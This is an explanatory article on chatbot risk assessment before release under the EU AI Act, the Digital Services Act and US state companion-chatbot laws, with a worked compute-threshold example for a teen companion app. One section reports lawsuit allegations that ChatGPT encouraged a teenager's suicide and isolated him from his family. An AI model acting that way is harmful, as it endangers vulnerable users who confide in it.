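# Risk assessment before releasing a chatbot: what the EU AI Act and other rules require

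## Models, chat products and the duties that apply before release

In a pre-release risk assessment, a developer systematically examines the harm a product could do and records the findings before the public can use it. Makers of medicines and aircraft have done this for decades. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before most legislators required anything similar, and the duties written since then are spread across many statutes. The most detailed are in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In the United States, the rules come mostly from individual states, especially California and New York.

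The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, lists the law's four risk levels for AI products: banned practices, high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, limited-risk products, and everything else. An ordinary chatbot is normally a limited-risk product, so its maker mainly has to disclose that it is a machine. The Act separately places duties on the companies that train the large models inside chatbots. A developer therefore first has to know whether a given rule applies to the chatbot or to the model inside it.

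### The model, the product and the service

The core of a chatbot is its model, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training on text and other data, that a computer uses to work out a reply to whatever the user types. The EU AI Act classes a model as a general-purpose AI model when it can handle many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. A model on its own has no chat window, user accounts or age check. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The AI system is the product people use. An online service, such as a social network or a search engine, may carry that product to its users. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), governs those services and puts its heaviest duties on the very large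 ones.

Three companies can be involved in one chat app. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A start-up rents that access, writes a personality for the model, adds a memory of earlier conversations and a filter for dangerous messages, and releases the result as an app. A social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU then builds the app into its messaging screen.

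The laboratory is the model's provider, which the AI Act defines as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the laboratory must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and give the start-up enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the model is among the most capable, the laboratory must also assess systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

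The start-up is the system's provider. Its main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, are to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to avoid the banned practices, which include manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The social network must assess and reduce the risks of its service as a whole. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 118*, the DSA's risk-management rules also cover any AI system embedded in a very large platform, so the network must consider the chat app even though it did not build it.

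Supervision follows the same division. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities would normally supervise the start-up's app. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes two large exceptions. It puts the AI Office in charge of systems inside very large platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The AI Office would therefore take over supervision of the start-up's app once the social network embedded it.

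One company may also hold all the roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT, builds the product and runs the service. When a company puts its own model into its own product, Recital 97 treats the model as "placed on the market", the legal term for first making a model or system available in the EU. The model duties then apply in addition to the product duties.

OpenAI became subject to the service duties later. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 because it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May, a law firm, counts only 28 services in the DSA's top tier. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 119*, a chatbot can count as a search engine when it searches websites in general and works the results into its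 answers. OpenAI was given four months to comply with additional obligations, including assessing the service's effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. ChatGPT had by then been available for almost four years, so service duties can begin long after a chatbot's first release. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the decision could have far-reaching effects on the products of leading AI companies, though they expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision unfolds.

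The line between model and product is less clear in practice than in the recital. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found about half as many definitions of an AI model as of an AI system, and many of the model definitions describe a model only by its relation to a system. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

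Two cases show why the distinction between a model and the product built on it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. It put the fault on them and not on the underlying model because components of the app had drawn the material out. A test of the model alone could easily have missed the problem. In Italy, the data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures to the product, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

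### Who checks the assessment, and when

Laws that require a risk assessment differ in who must review it. In a self-assessment, the developer examines its own product, keeps a record, and releases the product when satisfied. Notification requires the developer to also tell an authority about the product, but the developer can release it without waiting for a reply. In an independent audit, an outside firm checks the developer's work. Official approval is the strictest requirement, since the product stays off the market until an authority or a state-authorised body approves it.

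The EU uses all of these, but for chatbots it relies mainly on self-assessment and notification. Companies that train the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks themselves. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The AI Office then holds "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which it prefers to try before using its formal powers.

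A provider may also assess for itself whether a product should be classified as high-risk when the product's use is on the Act's high-risk list. If it concludes that the product poses no significant risk, it must document that conclusion before release, and national authorities may ask to see it. The Commission wanted to drop the accompanying duty to register such products in an EU database, but according to Cooley, another law firm, Parliament and the member states kept the registration in a simplified form.

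The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit. When an AI system is part of such a service, the Digital Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the starting point for examining it. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

An ordinary chat app can go on the market in the EU without official approval, which few AI systems need. Some high-risk systems must have a conformity assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. Among the uses on the AI Act's own list, the EU currently requires this only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance.

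Developers don't need permission under the main US state laws either. These laws require developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework or assessing risks to children, and rely on lawsuits or penalties afterwards. California's Senate Bill 243, for instance, lets families sue developers who fail to comply, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. The same release describes two follow-up bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which as of April 2026 called for annual risk assessments, public incident reporting and auditing standards from the state's attorney general. The auditing standards would move California some way towards outside checking.

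### Why companion chatbots drew lawmakers' attention

A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, though the legal definition varies by state. Much of the pressure to regulate these products came from lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations had become but did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued in a filing that the chatbot had directed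 Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* treats ChatGPT as a defective product, and its first two claims allege strict liability for the product's design and for failure to warn. The family's lawyer told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". On that theory, what OpenAI tested before launch becomes evidence. Plaintiffs already had some encouragement from an earlier, similar case against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, in which the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

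Legislators have sometimes been less careful than the courts to distinguish allegations from proven facts. The release from Wicks's office presents several of the Raines' allegations as established fact. In it, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of the California bills, calls what happened to Adam Raine a warning and "not an edge case". His mother, Maria Raine, testified for the bills. California has since enacted Adam's Law, which requires an operator (the company that makes a companion chatbot available in the state) to evaluate four kinds of harm to a child. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share the same counsel and large identical passages.

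### When the duties begin

The table gives the main dates as of 5 December 2026. Most of the EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the later deadline for older models comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Date | Place | Law or duty that starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU | AI Act: duties for general-purpose AI models |
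| 5 November 2025 | New York | AI companion law (General Business Law, Article 47) |
| 1 January 2026 | California | Senate Bill 243 |
| 1 January 2026 | California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | AI Act: enforcement of the model duties; chatbot disclosure rule |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | AI Act: ban on sexual deepfake tools |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | RAISE Act |
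| 2 August 2027 | EU | AI Act: model duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | AI Act: rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list (postponed) |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | AI Act: rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (postponed) |

The Digital Omnibus introduced the two postponements. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready and member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and pushed the first date back by sixteen months and the second by twelve.

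The Omnibus changed little for most chat products, because it left the model duties, their enforcement and the disclosure rule on schedule. It gave makers of products on the market before 2 August 2026 an extra four months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. That extension ended on 2 December 2026.

A model's duties also depend on its release date. They have applied to new models since August 2025, although the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, while most older models have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, two chat apps that look alike to users may therefore run on models with quite different obligations. Similarly, if a product is lawfully on the market before the new high-risk date, the high-risk rules will generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Developers revise chat products constantly, so any that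 are high-risk may not keep this exemption for long.

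## Working out which duties a chatbot falls under

A developer can work out most of its duties from a few facts about its chatbot: who trained the model, how much computation the training took, what the developer changed afterwards, what the finished product can do, and where people can use it. In the EU, the facts about training determine which company is responsible for the model and how much that company must do. In California and the other US states that regulate companion chatbots, a developer's duties depend almost entirely on the product.

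The worked example is an invented companion app for people aged 13 and over. A small firm offers it in California and in the EU, where it has 800,000 monthly users. The app has a persistent memory, so it can bring up what a user confided months earlier. It runs on an open-weight model, meaning the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download. The model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The firm then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on 2 billion tokens so that it would talk like a friend.

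### Estimating the computation

The AI Act measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximation that works for many language models:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training the example app's model therefore took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm's fine-tuning took 6 × 70 billion × 2 billion, or about 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

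The approximation suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only a fraction of them at a time, it is better to multiply by the number in use. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. In a European Commission example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, as long as they write down their assumptions.

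The table compares the example app's two figures with the thresholds that matter under the AI Act.

| Question | Threshold | Example app | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP; generates text | Yes |
| Does the Act presume systemic risk? | More than 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
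| Does fine-tuning make the firm a model provider? | More than a third of the original training, here 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP | No |

Each of these answers has exceptions that the arithmetic alone won't reveal.

### General-purpose models and their providers

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks it can perform, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission decided it could not list all the relevant abilities, and chose training computation as a substitute that even small developers could check. It settled on 10^23 FLOP because that is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. In its public consultation, it had proposed a different figure based on a sample that included several smaller models. It later judged those models unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits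 had trained them purely for research. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives the threshold as 10^23.

The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training compute was below the threshold. The example app's model is clearly general-purpose, because its training took 63 times the indicative amount and it can draft a contract or write code as well as chat. The test concerns what the model can do, so it doesn't matter that the firm uses it only for companionship.

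The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them should expect to defend its reasoning.

The provider of a general-purpose model is normally its developer, but an app maker could easily miss one exception. According to the European Commission, if a developer releases a model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a firm that builds it into an EU product anyway becomes the model's provider and takes on the model duties. The maker of the example app therefore has to read the model's licence before doing any calculations. In the example, the developer released the model in the EU and the licence does not rule out use there.

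The licence also affects how much the firm can expect to learn about the model. Providers of free and open-source models need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, unless the model carries systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must do more than publish the parameters. The licence must not forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users, and the developer must not charge for the model in other ways. If the example app's model qualifies, its developer has no duty under the Act to explain the model's limitations to the firm, which may have to find them through its own testing.

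### Systemic risk and notification

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and under the European Commission's *Recital 111* it should do so as algorithms and hardware improve.

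The word "cumulative" makes this count broader than the one for general-purpose models. As a rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Computation for safety testing, or for failed experiments that only informed the staff, does not count.

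The example app's model probably stays below the threshold on this wider count too. If the estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP were 30% too low, the true figure would be about 8.2 × 10^24. If the estimate is right, the developer would have needed another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of uncounted work to reach the threshold. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so that is enough to produce 26 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, well over the number in the whole training set. An outside firm can't verify this directly, but it can check the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish and keep up to date.

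A provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission. The 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 52* allows at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The deadline can fall long before release. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The two weeks begin then if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, the company must keep monitoring its actual and expected use of computing power. In the notification, the company gives the amount of computation to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

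The provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the model duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't help, because the Commission treats them as reducing a systemic risk that still exists. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission compares it with the best models at the time of notification and considers how far its computation exceeds the threshold. As the leading models improve, a model just over 10^25 FLOP should therefore become easier to exempt, even if the threshold stays the same. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

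The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission designated the example app's model, the additional duties would fall on the model's developer, and the firm that makes the app would still be only the provider of a system.

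### Changing somebody else's model

The European Commission holds someone who modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, responsible for the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the comparison depends on the amount of training data. The maker of the example app used 2 billion tokens, 1/7,500 of the 15 trillion used to train the original model. It would become a model provider only after training on more than 5 trillion tokens, 2,500 times as many as it used. The same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so the Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models alike.

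A modifier often doesn't know how much computation the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount, it compares the computation used for its own modification with a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The example app's fine-tuning would still use about a fortieth of the lower figure.

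The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. A company that does reach them has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, anyone who crosses the threshold becomes the provider of another such model and must notify the Commission and assess the risks. When a company fine-tunes a model through its developer's online service and never holds the parameters, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

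Under the AI Act, the maker of the example app therefore counts only as the provider of an AI system. The app also has far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users at which the heaviest duties for online services begin.

### Which chatbots count as companions

State companion-chatbot laws apply according to what a chatbot can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of Senate Bill 243, covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Unlike the state laws on frontier models, it sets no minimum number of users and no computation threshold. A small European firm that offers such a chatbot to users in California also counts as an operator under the law.

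The example app clearly fits this definition. A general assistant, such as one people use for homework and emails, is harder to classify. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the test depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. An assistant that remembers past conversations and can meet a user's social needs when asked probably counts as a companion chatbot in California, even if its maker advertises it as an office tool.

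The law excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. The word "only" makes this exclusion hard for a general assistant to qualify for, since people also use such products for companionship and advice. The law also excludes video-game characters that can't talk about anything outside the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Adam's Law keeps all these exclusions and adds two, for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education and for employers that provide one to their own staff.

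Even a bot with an obvious commercial purpose may fall within the definition in Senate Bill 243. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the governor signed the bill, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) imagine a hotel's virtual concierge that books rooms but also remembers returning guests and tries to keep them talking. They think the definition could cover it, as well as a "study buddy" that encourages students over many sessions. These are lawyers' warnings to clients, and a court might well read the customer-service exclusion more generously. Still, a developer should look for the same features in its own product, namely memory and a personality meant to keep people engaged.

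In California, the operator of an assistant without memory has a better argument that the law doesn't cover it. The argument might not succeed, because the law doesn't define "interaction", so "multiple interactions" could mean several conversations or several exchanges within one. The argument is weaker if the assistant has memory that is switched off in the settings. Adam's Law requires operators to disable persistent memory by default for children, which would make little sense if doing so took the chatbot outside the law.

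Removing memory would achieve even less in some other states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that most of the twelve laws cover only bots with human-like features that sustain relationships. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which take effect in 2027, are broader and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video. A general assistant does this from its first reply, so it falls under these laws even if it has no memory, unless an exception for business or other narrow uses applies. A company that releases one assistant across the United States may therefore find it simplest to assume that the assistant is a companion chatbot in every state.

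The operator's duties then depend on its users' ages. According to Eichen and Leong, an operator that identifies and excludes minors must, under Adam's Law, check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Most of the other new duties, including the risk assessment before release, apply only to operators that admit minors. The example app accepts users aged 13 and over, so its maker will have to meet the full set of duties from 1 July 2027.

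### What compute thresholds miss

The obvious objection to the EU's thresholds is that they have little to do with how a companion app harms people. The example app invites 13-year-olds to confide in it and remembers what they tell it, but the AI Act does not require a systemic-risk assessment of its model because training the model took too little computation. A model a tenth of the size would be even further below the threshold, yet the app might be no safer. The fine-tuning could make the app possessive or sexually suggestive, but it took only about 0.013% of the original computation, so the one-third rule does not apply.

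The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The proxy is weaker for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, because the Commission's counting rules leave out the computation that went into the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than you would expect from its counted computation.

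In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can create systemic risk without being among the most capable. They are concerned about bias, because a slight political or cultural slant that matters little in one conversation could shift opinion across millions. They expect such harms to be less severe than those of the most capable models, but "almost certainly materialising right now". They propose that model providers above certain thresholds report their monthly user numbers.

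Counting users would do little about the example app, however. The harms Röttger and colleagues describe depend on very wide use, whereas a companion chatbot can seriously harm one isolated teenager even if few other people use it. The Act already presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but that figure is hard to apply to a model anyone can download without registering. Counting users also raises a legal difficulty, because the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, while Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative ground. Röttger and colleagues think the Commission could take reach into account, but a provider whose model was widely used but much less capable than the leading models could use that definition to argue against designation.

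Defenders of the thresholds can reply that they are meant to identify the few companies that train the most powerful models, not to pick out dangerous apps. But the disclosure rule and the bans on certain practices apply to products of any size. The European Commission names "AI social companions" among the systems that the disclosure rule covers.

The reply correctly describes what the thresholds are for, but the AI Act still has a gap. It requires that a teenager be told a companion chatbot is artificial, but for a limited-risk product it generally doesn't require the much heavier duty of assessing in advance what the chatbot might do to that teenager. Lowering the threshold wouldn't close the gap. At 10^24 FLOP, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to assess systemic risks, but the firm that turned the model into a companion for 13-year-olds would have the same duties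 as before.

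## Preparing documentation and choosing a risk-management standard

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply even if the model carries no systemic risk.

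The firm behind the example app has none of these duties because it is not a model provider. But it has to understand the model before it can judge what the finished app might do, so it depends on the model provider's documentation.

### What the provider records

*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the contents of the documentation for the authorities. The documentation begins with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture, the number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the licence. The provider then explains how it built the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the training optimises for, where the data came from, and how it selected and cleaned the data and looked for unsuitable sources and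 bias. It also reports the computation, training time and energy consumption. If it doesn't know the energy consumption, it may estimate it from the computing resources.

*Annex XII* is the shorter list, for companies building on the model. It repeats the general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum input length and the software the model needs. It includes the type and origin of the training data but leaves out computation, energy and the reasons for design choices.

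Testing gets little space in either list. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the model's testing process and evaluation results, but Annex XI specifies what to record about evaluations only for models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and under the Code of Practice they send the AI Office a separate Model Report. Annex XII doesn't list test results, so a provider could cover every item in it without telling the example app's maker about any tests. That might still breach Article 53, because the annex is only a minimum and the information must give companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

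### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two lists in one Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each item. Providers give companies building on the model the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its items and state the legal basis and purpose, and national authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

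Some recipients also get more precise information than others. The table shows what each would learn about the example app's model if its provider had signed the Code and did not qualify for the open-source exemption. The last column comes from the public summary of training content.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
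| Architecture | General description | General description | General description | Not required |
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion | Not required |
| Amount of training text | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not required | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Origin of the data | Types of source and how the provider chose them | Types of source and how the provider chose them | Types of source | Types of source, large public datasets, main websites |
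| Training computation | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 10^24 FLOP | Not required | Not required |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Not required | Not required |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Reasons for training choices | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Hardware and software needed | Not required | Not required | Yes | Not required |

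The recommended answer lengths are 20 words for the architecture, 200 for the intended uses and 400 for the training process. The Form has no field for evaluation results.

A provider that signs the Code must have all this ready when it places the model on the market. It must keep the documentation up to date and retain earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. It must also publish contact details so that companies building on the model can request any other information they need to understand its limitations or comply with the Act. The provider must reply within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional, but it may protect trade secrets.

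Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can sign only part of it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency chapter. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Showing compliance is easier for signatories, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

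### The copyright policy and the public summary

The open-source exemption covers neither the copyright policy nor the public summary. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces the Code's copyright chapter. Signatories put their policy in a single document and make specific staff responsible for it. Their web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, must not get around paywalls and must skip sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can list what they should not access. Signatories also take technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

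For the summary, providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have to name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text or images. Those that collected web pages list the top 10% of domain names by volume, while smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers also state whether they trained the model on users' conversations or text from other AI models, and what they did to remove illegal content. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, which the Commission accepts may be a trade secret.

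The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A provider that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few companies complied at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They checked each one against up to 242 points and graded its transparency and its usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models got an A and an A+. A similar file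 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary, got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Two of the three researchers belong to the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued to count published and missing summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared in August, days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The lab's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Small open projects hold most of the top places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+.

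These grades are the researchers' own, and a C doesn't necessarily mean a breach. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more. A company that trains only on licensed data can also score well with little effort, because the template requires few details about such data. The missing website lists are harder to excuse because the template requires them. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the sites it crawled. The lab also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether the company used one.

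### What the maker of the example app can learn

If the example app's model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the firm has to rely on what the provider publishes. The exemption requires the provider to publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The public summary of the training data should also show which languages the data covers and whether it includes social media posts or users' conversations, but the summary for an older model may not appear until August 2027.

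If the model doesn't qualify, the provider must supply the Annex XII information. The app's maker can then ask for more, and a provider that has signed the Code should answer within 14 days. Useful questions include how the model responds when a user mentions self-harm, in which languages the provider tested this, whether the responses get worse in long conversations, and whether light fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals. The provider may well reply that it has never tested these things.

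Even full answers would describe only the original model, so the firm will have to find out for itself whether its fine-tuning made the model less cautious and how the app uses what a teenager confided months earlier.

The firm should also keep its own record of the fine-tuning data. Article 53 doesn't require one, and the original provider has never seen the data. Without that record, the app's documentation would cover the 15 trillion tokens of general text but not the much smaller set that gave the companion its personality.

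### Standards for organising the assessment

These documentation duties don't specify a method for assessing the app, but its maker could use one from a published standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the best-known international standards for this purpose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a free alternative.

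| Standard | What the user produces | Certification | Legal effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company-wide policies, risk assessments, controls and audit records | Yes, by outside bodies | No presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | A list of risks, with a decision on how to treat each | No, guidance only | No presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
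| ISO/IEC 42005 | An assessment of one system's effects on people and society | No, guidance only | No presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | A description of the system and its risks, test results and a plan of action | No | Voluntary, but can support a defence in Texas |
| EN 18286 | A quality management system for a company that provides AI systems | Outside audit possible | Presumption of compliance with the Act's quality-management duties for high-risk systems |
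| Other European standards in preparation | Depends on the subject, such as risk management or data | Not yet | None until the EU's Official Journal lists them |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work as a whole. The company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, selects controls and checks whether they work. An outside body can then certify the company. The certificate covers the management process and does not show that a particular chatbot is safe, so a certified company could still release a companion chatbot that replies badly to a suicidal teenager.

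The certificate also has little legal effect under EU law. In May 2024 the AI Office signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act in every respect, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The standard is not part of EU harmonisation. It fits the Act poorly partly because a company using it largely sets its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses a product's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

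The other two ISO/IEC standards are closer to what the example app's maker has to do. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts general risk management to AI. An organisation using it decides what level of risk is acceptable, identifies and analyses the risks, chooses how to treat them, and keeps a record. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is a guide to assessing the impact of a single system. The app's maker would describe the intended users and foreseeable misuse, such as a lonely 14-year-old treating the app as a therapist. It would then work out who the app could help or harm, including non-users such as parents, and what to do about the harms.

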